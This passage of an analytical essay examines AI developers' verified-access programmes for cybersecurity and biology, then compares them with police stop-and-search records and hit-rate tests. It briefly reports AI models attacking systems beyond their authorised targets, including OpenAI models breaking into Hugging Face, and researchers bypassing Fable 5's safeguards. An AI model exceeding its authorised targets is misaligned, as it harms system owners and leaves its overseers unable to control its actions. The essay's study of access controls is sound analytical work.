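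Organisations apply separately. OpenAI may ask about their security skills, the work they plan to do and the account they expect to use. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or extend it to customers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access, as they stood in May. The user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. With default access, either a safeguard flagged the chat or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the attack against a live address, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber,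 a more permissive version for users who had passed stronger checks, built the tool and used it successfully on a test server.

Neither request mentioned the user's job or permission, so the difference came from the level of access. But the second request also didn't mention who owned the live address, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's published reply contains no question about it. The reply depended on a decision OpenAI had made about the user, perhaps weeks earlier, without knowing about this address.

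The August figures show how much the tier matters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the safeguards around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse nearly all these requests. Red users get a model with different training. Because the test covers only high-risk work, it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

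In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easily hacked services, the model went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none when it also had safety instructions. The training makes the model less likely to stray from its assignment, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't help if the user lies about the assignment, because the model can keep to the target it was given and still attack a system that belongs to somebody else.

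### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's equivalent had a single level of access until October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
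| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and organisations must attest that they have certain security controls.

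Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence that they do security testing. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must name its leader and show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through an independent security audit. The team must also provide certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

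The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anyone who applies for an upper tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while they wait.

Anthropic has also changed its targets since the new tiers began. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days for every tier. The two-day target for Defense Access makes that tier much more useful to someone with an urgent problem, but it is still too slow for a company that discovers an intruder at midnight and hasn't applied.

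Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and must name a company officer who takes responsibility.

At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service so nobody can use it), physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, even from a user whose identity it has checked. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may sometimes mistakenly block approved users doing permitted work.

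### Biology and medicine

Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place at every tier of cybersecurity approval, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with a biological virus.

OpenAI offers biologists several routes to access. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate life-science work after providing information about themselves and their proposed uses. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, has its own application process. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, this process is open to eligible business customers and, through a separate plan, to academic laboratories at US universities. Paying for a subscription doesn't automatically give access.

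Anthropic was slower to loosen its restrictions on biology. Its *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) said Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By September, vetted researchers could seek looser biology safeguards through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

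These programmes serve medical research more than medical care. A pharmaceutical company fits them well, and a hospital with a research department might too. The nurse asking about drug combinations from her own phone would have trouble using them because they are built around vetted organisations. A programme for clinicians could link her account to her licence, but that wouldn't verify her purpose.

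### What remains a matter of trust

Applicants to the security programmes mix facts that a developer can check with statements that it mostly has to accept.

| | What the developer can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, live selfie | The same person uses the account later |
| Employer | Registration number, company email address | The company does the work it describes |
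| Skill | Certificates, credit for discovering flaws | The skill serves defence |
| Account security | Security keys, some account settings | The company screens its staff and controls its devices |
| Permission | A past contract or test report | The owner has agreed to the next test |

The biggest gap in verification is permission to test. When in-house teams apply, Anthropic requires them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, but they haven't yet planned most of the tests. An accredited testing firm may qualify without showing Anthropic any client's consent. A redacted contract shows that a firm once had a client, but that client's permission doesn't cover anyone else's network.

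OpenAI said in May that responsibly expanding access required more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check mostly deals with the first. Some technical checks establish more than identity. Anthropic has applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. A developer could use a similar check to confirm that a user controls the system they want to test. But that would help only with the user's own systems, since a tester hired by a client often doesn't control the client's.

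Companies also attest to controls that Anthropic may never see. For Red Team Access, these include background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software can enforce a few requirements, such as the rules on API keys (passwords that programs use to reach the model), by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. From June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security, but let organisations attest instead that their own login system resisted phishing.

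Verification moves the unverifiable claim from the chat to the application form. This is still an improvement, because a registered company has more to lose by lying than someone with a free account. But a single attestation covers thousands of later requests, which someone other than the signer may send.

How much this improvement is worth depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, 570 honest users and 50 liars all claimed a professional purpose, and each misuse did 50 times as much harm as a legitimate use did good. Helping all of them produced a net loss of 1,930 units. If an application process stopped 45 of the liars but also put off 57 honest users, the result would be a net gain of 513 − (5 × 50) = 263 units. But if each misuse did 1,000 times as much harm, the harm from even one remaining liar would outweigh the good from all 513 honest users. These figures are invented, but they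 show why it is reasonable to require stricter evidence for the upper tiers. The limits of 75 and 25 users restrict how many people one mistaken approval can let in, though they don't make an organisation any more honest.

### When Anthropic couldn't check nationality

Verification also fails when a developer suddenly needs a fact it hasn't collected, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after releasing the models. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

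Anthropic had updated its privacy policy earlier that month to let it require an image of a government ID in some circumstances. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s new ID checks for Claude won’t save Fable 5* judged that this probably wouldn't bring the model back. One reason for doubt is that an ordinary US driving licence confirms a person's name and age but not their citizenship. Anthropic also accepts driving licences for the Cyber Verification Program, so it could verify a security researcher's identity without knowing their nationality.

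Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned on June 26, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, so it had a short list of known organisations to work from. Fable 5 returned because the government lifted the controls, not because of better identity checks.

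Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Employers are often better able to check nationality than developers, since many already have passport or immigration records for their staff. A developer that left the check to employers would be relying on their word, unless it inspected the records itself.

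### Individuals and small firms

Access programmes tend to favour organisations that already have paperwork. A freelance penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled, and a testing firm founded six months ago may need an accreditation that older competitors can do without. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the independent volunteers who maintain open-source software remain exposed to automated attacks. Those companies often depend on the volunteers' code, so excluding the volunteers could hurt the companies too.

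The developers have partly answered this objection. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to independent researchers and open-source maintainers with a paid plan, and includes its Mythos models. OpenAI is extending early access to GPT-6 Astra, its strongest general model, to some individual researchers through Daybreak Blue. In February it committed $10 million in credits to security teams, and in September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access, training and support for people protecting essential services. Subsidies help organisations that can't afford the tools, but they don't help a competent researcher whose application fails.

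Such a researcher may also struggle to find out what went wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Persona's identity check succeeded but OpenAI's application kept failing. The user says support staff couldn't explain or escalate the problem, and that Anthropic's programme had approved the same person instantly. We have only the user's account, and passing an identity check doesn't entitle anyone to approval. But OpenAI confirms its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. It also admits it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of its own technical error, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

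Requiring more from individuals than from organizations is easier to justify for the most dangerous work, because individuals have no employer to supervise them and no business contract to lose. Rejecting applicants without saying why is harder to justify, since telling an honest applicant that a document has expired or a name doesn't match reveals very little, even though a more detailed explanation could help a liar prepare a better application.

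### Privacy, stolen accounts and insiders

Verified users also give up some privacy. They may have to submit a passport and a selfie, and let the developer retain conversations about weaknesses in their own systems. Gizmodo describes an angry reaction to Anthropic's June policy, with some people warning of an internet where technology companies act as "digital bouncers". Anthropic replies in part that nobody needs the programme for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control, which would help a bank more than an independent researcher. Someone must still hold the identity documents of people whose accounts are attractive to criminals.

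These accounts are worth stealing because an attacker who gets into one inherits its permissions without having to lie. With OpenAI's physical keys, a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. A user who has lost every key must still wait 48 hours after entering a valid recovery code, which gives the owner time to notice a theft. Anthropic's API keys expire, which limits how long a stolen one works. These measures offer little protection once an attacker controls a computer on which an approved user has already logged in. Anthropic's stricter requirements for devices in the upper tiers are a sensible response to that risk, provided that companies meet them.

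An insider is harder to stop because everything on the application can be true, including the name, employer and certificates. The person may have joined for legitimate work and only later decided to misuse the access. Background checks mostly reveal past misconduct. Anthropic lets only members of the team named in the application use the upper tiers, which narrows the list of suspects, but monitoring has to catch the misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

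### Who decides who is a defender?

The programmes give a few companies considerable power over a profession. Anthropic may refuse an organisation because its main business isn't defensive, because Anthropic can't confirm what it does, or because a government might force it to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These worries about where a dangerous tool might end up are reasonable, but an honest security firm can't change the laws of the country it operates in. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

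Government involvement solves some of these problems and creates others. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, and the public can hold them to account in ways it can't hold a private firm. But US officials help decide who gets Specialized Access, and a power company in another country may not want its defences to depend on them. The June order also showed how quickly a government can take access away from everyone, including people it didn't mean to exclude.

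TechInformed reports that OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced capabilities to a few chosen organisations. Each gatekeeper also has less power when several developers run separate programmes. The forum user whom OpenAI turned away could still use Claude. But a dishonest applicant can also try several companies, and needs only one of them to make a mistake.

### Models that ask nothing

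Anyone who can download a capable open-weight model can avoid verification. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws behind the June order, which Fable 5 had found when Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Checking users' passports before giving them that particular help would have burdened honest people and barely delayed anyone else.

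The argument is weaker for the strongest models. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Shao reports that this was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, then considered a leading model for such work. The studies may also have differed in effort, but an attacker with an older open-weight model would probably have found far fewer. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber therefore gives defenders some time to fix the flaws before attackers find them.

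O'Shei accepts that this head start is welcome but points out that similar models will eventually become widely accessible. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws people fix before then. Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of the 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in its Firefox browser. A volunteer-run project with the same kinds of flaws and nobody free to fix them gains much less from the head start. As open-weight models catch up, developers also have less reason to demand documents for help that those models can also give, and could reserve the strictest checks for what only their newest models can do.

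## What happens in policing when an officer's own account is the test?

A police officer has usually passed stricter vetting than most members of a verified access programme. The force has checked the officer's identity and background, provided training and appointed a supervisor. But an officer's power to search someone in the street depends on the officer's own reason, which nobody else can easily check. New York's police recorded these reasons, and what officers found, for millions of stops, and inspectors have sampled similar records in England and Wales.

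### The American and British tests

On October 31, 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden watched two men on a street corner. According to Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio*, they took turns walking past a jeweller's window, about a dozen times in all, then talked to a third man. McFadden suspected a planned robbery, patted the men down and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) allowed police to stop a person briefly on reasonable suspicion, and to frisk them (pat down their outer clothing) if the officer reasonably suspects they are armed and dangerous. William Douglas, the only dissenter, objected that police could now act on less evidence than a judge would need to issue a warrant.

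In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets officers search people for stolen or prohibited articles if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under the code of practice for these searches, *PACE Code A 2023* (2023), the officer must genuinely suspect that the search will find the article, and the suspicion must rest on facts, information or intelligence that would lead a reasonable person to the same conclusion. A person's race, age or known criminal record can't contribute to the grounds unless the police have a description of a particular suspect. A hunch that the officer can't explain is never enough, and officers may not detain someone first and look for grounds afterwards.

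American courts ignore the officer's private motives and consider only whether the facts justified the stop. If an officer testifies that a man kept touching his waistband, a judge can decide whether that was suspicious. But without a camera or another witness, the judge has little way of knowing whether it happened.

### New York's tick-box form

Black and Hispanic residents whom police had stopped sued New York City in *Floyd v. City of New York*. Neither side disputed that the city's police made over 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) held the city liable for unconstitutional stops and racial discrimination.

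| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Stops that led to a frisk | 52% |
| Frisks that found a weapon | 1.5% |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 6% |
| Stops that led to a summons | 6% |
| Stops that led to no further action | 88% |

Officers frisked people about 2.3 million times and found about 34,000 weapons. Scheindlin thought even the 12% of stops ending in an arrest or summons overstated how often officers' suspicions were right. Many summonses were probably for offences too minor to justify a stop, and some arrests were for reasons unrelated to the original suspicion, such as an old warrant.

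Officers had to complete a form after each stop, mostly by ticking boxes. From 2004 to 2009, excluding stops prompted by a radio message, they ticked "high crime area" on 55% of forms and "furtive movements" on 42%. They could tick either box without describing what they had seen. Stops were 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers left the first box blank, and 18% more likely when they left the second blank. Perhaps officers fell back on these reasons when they had little else to write. Whatever the cause, a tick was slight evidence against the stop. A user's claim to be a professional could likewise count against them once liars have learned to make it.

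Officers ticked "high crime area" at about the same rate regardless of the precinct's crime level. One testified that his entire former precinct was a high crime area. Another officer, who made an unusually large number of stops, ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms during a sample quarter in 2009.

Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor and the plaintiffs' expert, used the forms to estimate how many stops were unlawful. He assumed every form was accurate. A few reasons, such as an apparent drug deal, were enough to justify a stop on their own, but weaker ones, such as furtive movements, needed a second ticked box. He found that about 6% of the stops, or 200,000, apparently lacked reasonable suspicion. Scheindlin treated that figure as a bare minimum because the method accepted a form with only "furtive movements" and "high crime area" ticked. An officer could therefore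 make a failing form pass by ticking another box.

Officers may have learned to fill in the form in ways that passed Fagan's test. The share of stops that failed it fell from 6.45% in 2004–2009 to 4.43% in 2010–2012, and the city's experts said that officers' use of stops had steadily improved. But between 2004 and 2009, the average number of boxes officers ticked also rose, from 1.01 to 1.47 on the front of the form and from 1.53 to 1.93 on the back. Over the same years, the share of forms that didn't name a specific suspected crime rose from 1% to 36%, which is hard to reconcile with officers having better reasons for their stops. Scheindlin suggested that they had simply become better at filling in the form.

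This doesn't necessarily mean that most officers were lying. Scheindlin found that the department pressed them to make more stops without an adequate system to ensure the stops were justified. She also cited psychological research suggesting that people primed to look for crime are more likely to see a movement as suspicious. An officer who expects furtive movements may therefore honestly report seeing them.

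### Estimating the chance of finding a weapon

An average success rate can hide a mix of well-founded and hopeless stops, so Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, estimated the chance of success for each stop separately. They used stops for suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because whether the officer found a weapon directly tests that suspicion.

Goel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 of these stops from 2009 and 2010. The model used information available before the stop, such as the location, the time, the person's appearance and the reasons ticked on the form, to predict whether the officer would find a weapon. It also used how often officers had found weapons in nearby stops the year before. The researchers then applied the model to about 290,000 stops from 2011 and 2012, which they hadn't used to build it.

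Officers found a weapon in 3% of the later stops, usually a knife. In 43% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding one was below 1%, and in 19% it was below 0.5%. These estimates closely matched the results, overall and for different groups of people.

An officer may have noticed something that the form had no box for, making a particular stop more likely to find a weapon than the model's estimate. But such observations can't justify the low-chance stops as a group, because fewer than one in 100 of them found a weapon. If some of these officers had excellent unrecorded reasons, the others' reasons must have been even weaker than that rate suggests.

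Some recorded reasons were informative. A suspicious object, for example, was among the features that most increased the estimated chance of finding a weapon. Goel and colleagues calculated that officers could have found half the weapons by making only the most promising 6% of stops, and 90% by making the most promising 58%. By those figures, the remaining 120,000 or so stops yielded fewer than 900 weapons.

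### Missing reasons in England and Wales

British officers usually have to write down their grounds for a search, which should make stock answers easier to spot. *Stop and Search Powers* (2013), a report by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined 8,783 search records from all 43 forces. In 2,338 of the records (27%), the officer hadn't given reasonable grounds, and supervisors had approved many of these. Most officers had received no training in these powers since joining, and had picked up habits from colleagues.

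The BBC's *Police use of stop-and-search powers criticised by HMIC* reports the inspectorate's caution that this didn't necessarily make all those searches unlawful. An officer with good grounds may describe them badly, and inspectors who have only the record will wrongly fail that officer. They will also wrongly pass an officer who had no grounds but invented some and described them well.

Later inspections found fewer inadequate records. In 2015 the inspectorate found no reasonable grounds in 15% of 4,259 records, according to HuffPost UK's *Police Watchdog Takes Chief Constables To Task Over Stop And Search Records*. By 2017 the figure was 6%, according to Police Professional's *Forces ‘could and should’ improve use of stop search*, although eight forces still had more than 20 such records each.

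The records alone make it hard to tell whether officers had become more careful about searching or about writing up their grounds. Search results provide some independent evidence. Officers found the item they were looking for in 17% of searches in the 2015 sample, and in about a fifth of 577,054 searches in 2019–20, according to The Independent. Stopping the 15% of searches without recorded grounds would have raised the success rate from 17% to 20% if none of those searches would have found anything. The rise is therefore consistent with more careful searching, but it is small enough to have other causes, such as a change in the items officers were looking for.

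Recording some grounds is also a low standard. HMICFRS's *Police must show stop & search and use of force is fair* (2021) describes a review of the strength of the grounds in 9,378 records from 2019. The Independent reports that only a fifth were strong and 42% were moderate.

The problem still exists elsewhere in the United Kingdom. In July 2026, inspectors estimated that Northern Ireland's police had recorded reasonable grounds in 83.8% of cases, according to Police Professional's *PSNI stop and search hits 20-year low*. They examined only 105 records, so the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

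### Dropped drugs and the smell of cannabis

Until 1961, New York prosecutors could use drugs that the police had found in an unlawful search. That year, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court barred state courts from admitting such evidence. After the ruling, New York officers testified more often that the suspect had dropped the drugs on the ground as police approached. Picking up something that a person has thrown away isn't a search, so the drugs remained admissible.

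Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. Some of it was surely true, since people do try to get rid of drugs when they see the police. Officers also had little reason to mention a dropped packet before 1961, so part of the increase could reflect fuller accounts. But in 1970 Irving Younger, a New York judge, observed that testimony which would be unremarkable in a single case was appearing in hundreds of cases a year. Each officer's account was plausible, so a judge hearing one case had little basis for rejecting it, and the pattern became suspicious only when someone considered the cases together.

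An officer's claim to have smelled cannabis is even harder to check than a claim that someone dropped a packet, because the packet is physical evidence. A smell soon disappears, and a body-worn camera can't record it. If a search finds no cannabis, the officer may still have been right, since the person might have smoked earlier or stood near somebody who had. An officer therefore can't prove that there was a smell, and runs little risk by lying about it.

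The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells officers who suspect cannabis possession to consider other signs of whether the person has any at the time, such as their behaviour. Those signs don't confirm that the officer smelled cannabis, but they give a reviewer something more specific to assess, and a camera may have recorded them.

Reviewers can also compare the results of many searches. In 7% of the records examined in the 2017 inspection, officers gave the smell of cannabis as grounds. The success rate of these searches differed by eight percentage points between white and Black suspects. The inspectorate called this "troubling" because it suggested that officers may have searched Black people on weaker grounds. No single record could have revealed the difference, because officers gave the same reason in each.

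### Searches that never reach a court

A defendant can ask the court to exclude drugs or a weapon found in an unlawful search. If the search finds nothing, there is usually no prosecution in which to challenge it. The person searched can complain or sue, but few people will spend months on a lawsuit over a five-minute search.

Judges therefore see an unrepresentative sample. If every weapon found in a New York frisk had led to a court hearing, judges would have heard about roughly 34,000 successful frisks and none of the 2.25 million that found no weapon. A judge who heard about "furtive movements" only in cases where officers found a weapon might well conclude that such movements were a good sign of one.

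Scheindlin quoted Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson's 1949 warning that courts never hear about many unlawful searches of innocent people. Her case was an exception because the plaintiffs challenged the department's practice as a whole. Even so, testimony about just 19 stops took weeks. For the rest, she had to rely on the forms, which gave only the officers' side. Officers also failed to complete a form for some stops, and the department had no reliable way to tell how often.

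Internal supervision could fill this gap, because a supervisor can examine unsuccessful searches too. In England and Wales, the code required supervisors to monitor searches in 2013, but the inspectorate found that year that supervisors had approved many inadequate records. Only seven of the 43 forces recorded how often officers found the item they were looking for, so most supervisors couldn't have compared officers' reasons with what the searches found.

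### What hit rates can reveal about bias

Broad discretion also lets officers apply different standards to different people. An officer can require strong evidence before searching a white driver but only weak evidence before searching a Black driver, and write the same reason on both forms. The outcome test is meant to detect this by comparing hit rates between groups. A hit rate is the share of searches that find what the officer was looking for. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, a larger share of those searches should find nothing.

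Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) explain in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* why this can go wrong. A biased officer sets a lower threshold of suspicion for one group, so the best evidence of bias would come from people who only just meet their group's threshold. But researchers usually see only the average for everyone officers searched, which also depends on how many people were far above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

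Suppose officers search any driver with at least a 20% chance of carrying something illegal. In group A, 100 drivers have a 20% chance and another 100 have a 60% chance. In group B, 150 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. Now suppose officers lower the threshold to 10% for group A alone and search another 100 of its drivers, each with a 10% chance. On average, the results would be as follows.

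| Group and threshold | Searches | Successful searches | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, searched at 20% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| B, searched at 20% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| A, searched at 10% | 300 | 90 | 30% |

When officers apply the same rule to both groups, the hit rates differ by ten percentage points, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against group B. The test also misses actual discrimination against group A, because the hit rates are identical in that case.

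Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people respond to the police. *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors*, a study of New York's stops, starts from models in which unbiased officers search the group with the lower hit rate less often until the rates are equal. Abrams and Goonetilleke explain that in one influential model, drivers also adjust how often they carry contraband, until everyone in a group is equally likely to carry it. The group's average hit rate then equals the chance of finding contraband in a borderline case. Assuming equal likelihood simplifies the mathematics, but it can't be quite right for New York, where Goel and colleagues found that the chance of finding a weapon varied greatly between stops.

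Other researchers try to estimate the threshold itself by combining hit rates with how often officers search each group. In the example, lowering the threshold for group A adds 100 searches as well as reducing the hit rate. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to over 60 million state patrol stops in 20 US states and finds evidence that officers applied a lower threshold when searching Black and Hispanic drivers. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) applies a test of this kind to New York's frisks. The test has to assume a mathematical form for how suspicion varies within each group, so it replaces one assumption with another, though probably a more realistic one.

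### How large were New York's racial disparities?

In the weapon stops that Goel and colleagues studied, officers found a weapon on 11% of white people, 3.6% of Hispanic people and 2.5% of Black people. Much of this difference was due to where officers made stops. The hit rate for white people was about 4.5 times the rate for Black people across the city, but 2.0 times on average within the same precinct and type of location. After also adjusting for other circumstances, Goel and colleagues estimated that officers would have found a weapon in 3.8% of similar stops of white people, compared with 2.5% for Black people.

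Officers stopped people on especially weak suspicion in public housing. They found weapons on about 1% of the Black people they stopped there. Goel and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been 1.3% if the same people had been white, and 2% if officers had stopped them on the street in the same precinct. So location mattered more than race in these stops. But the lower standard still burdened the residents, who were mostly Black or Hispanic, including those who had done nothing suspicious.

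An earlier study found much smaller disparities. The New York police asked RAND, a research organisation, to analyse about 500,000 stops from 2006. In the raw figures, officers frisked 45% of Black suspects and 29% of white suspects. Ridgeway (2008), in *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, a summary of the 2007 study, says the researchers matched stops on more than 25 features, including time, place and suspected crime. Officers frisked 42% of white suspects stopped in circumstances similar to those of Black suspects. They found contraband on 6.4% of these white suspects and 5.7% of Black suspects, and the difference for weapons alone was not significant.

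RAND also compared officers with colleagues who worked in similar places at similar times. Of the 2,756 most active officers, only 15 had stopped substantially more Black or Hispanic people than expected. RAND concluded that the department should keep monitoring the issue but didn't need to restructure its stop practices on a large scale.

Matching is useful because raw figures can mix up race with differences in location or suspected crime. But comparing officers with one another can't detect a bias they share. If every officer in a precinct applied the same lower standard to Black residents, none would stand out. RAND also couldn't assess another 15,855 officers this way, mostly because they had made too few stops, and it acknowledged their stops might still be a concern.

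Adjusting for the circumstances can remove evidence of bias too. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which also analyses New York's frisks, warns that adjusting for every recorded factor can understate an unjustified disparity. In 2010–2012, officers ticked "furtive movements" in 48% of stops of Black people and 40% of stops of white people. Scheindlin saw no evidence that Black people's movements were objectively more furtive. If officers were quicker to see a movement as furtive when a Black person made it, a researcher who compared only people with that box ticked would treat the biased judgement as a legitimate difference.

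RAND acknowledged that it relied on the officers' forms, but argued that misreporting would distort the results only if officers consistently recorded events differently for white and nonwhite people, and it had no evidence of such a pattern. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, responded in *Flawed Report Glosses Over Racial Disparities in NYPD's Stop-and-Frisk Practices* (2007) by calling for an independent analysis and complaining that the police department hadn't adequately shared its data. The New York City Police Foundation had sponsored the study, which is a reason to want the data open to others, but not to reject RAND's calculations.

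RAND and Goel et al. studied different years and different sets of stops, so their estimates needn't match. Both found that location and circumstances explained much of the raw disparity, but not all of it. They disagree mostly about how much remained, which depends heavily on which of the officers' reasons a researcher accepts as legitimate.

### Can a low hit rate be acceptable?

Reasonable suspicion requires less than probable cause, so officers will often find nothing even when a stop is lawful. American courts haven't set a minimum probability. Goel and colleagues note that a 1% chance of finding a weapon might be ten or more times the rate in the general population, given New York's strict gun laws. They think an above-average chance is too weak a standard, because the law requires suspicion about a particular person, but they leave the exact threshold to the courts.

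A search that finds nothing may also serve a purpose. Under the British code, the main aim of these powers is to let officers confirm or allay a suspicion without making an arrest. HMIC therefore regards clearing an innocent person as a valid outcome if the officer had reasonable grounds. It still treats the share of searches that find the item sought as a useful indication of how strong those grounds were. This seems right, because a single fruitless search proves very little, but an officer whose suspicions are wrong 99 times in 100 has a poor idea of what counts as grounds for suspicion.

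New York argued that many stops prevented crimes without leading to an arrest or summons, for example by interrupting someone who was studying a building before a burglary. Scheindlin accepted that this must have happened at some point, but the city offered no evidence at trial of even one stop that was lawful, prevented a crime and gave no grounds for an arrest. She didn't believe it happened often enough to explain the 88% of 4.4 million stops that ended without an arrest or summons.

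A hit rate can also be low because officers search many people. If they begin with the most suspicious, each additional search is less likely to succeed. Abrams and Goonetilleke examined stops in 16 US cities between 2019 and 2023, when frisks declined sharply. The share of frisks that found a gun rose in almost all the cities, which suggests that officers mostly gave up the frisks that were less likely to find one. The share still never exceeded 10% in any city. Hit rates for other contraband, mostly drugs, hardly changed. Abrams and Goonetilleke point out that this fits the law, since officers may frisk people only to protect themselves from weapons.

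The strongest defence of a low hit rate is deterrence. If people leave their guns at home because they expect the police to search them, officers will find few guns because the policy works. Hit rates can't show whether this is happening, since a useless policy could produce the same figures. The best evidence would come from crime rates. New York's crime fell substantially as its police adopted these stops in the early 1990s, but many other things changed there too. Abrams and Goonetilleke find little good evidence on whether the tactic reduces crime. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) reports that a study of London by Tiratelli and colleagues found some correlation with drug offences but a relatively limited effect on crime more broadly.

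Even a strong deterrent effect wouldn't be a reason to stop a particular person. Random searches might also deter people from carrying weapons, yet American law generally forbids them. Scheindlin therefore refused to consider whether the stops reduced crime. A police force that cites deterrence is defending the overall number of searches, but the officer's account is supposed to explain why this person was searched.

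## What changed when police had to record their reasons and have them checked?

On March 5, 2013, shortly before the *Floyd* trial began, James Hall, chief of patrol for the New York police, ordered officers to photocopy their notebook entry for each stop and give it to a supervisor after every shift. Officers were already supposed to describe each stop and their reasons for it in the notebook, as well as tick boxes on the form, but they hadn't had to hand in the notes. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) used the order to test whether officers choose their stops more carefully when they expect somebody to read their reasons.

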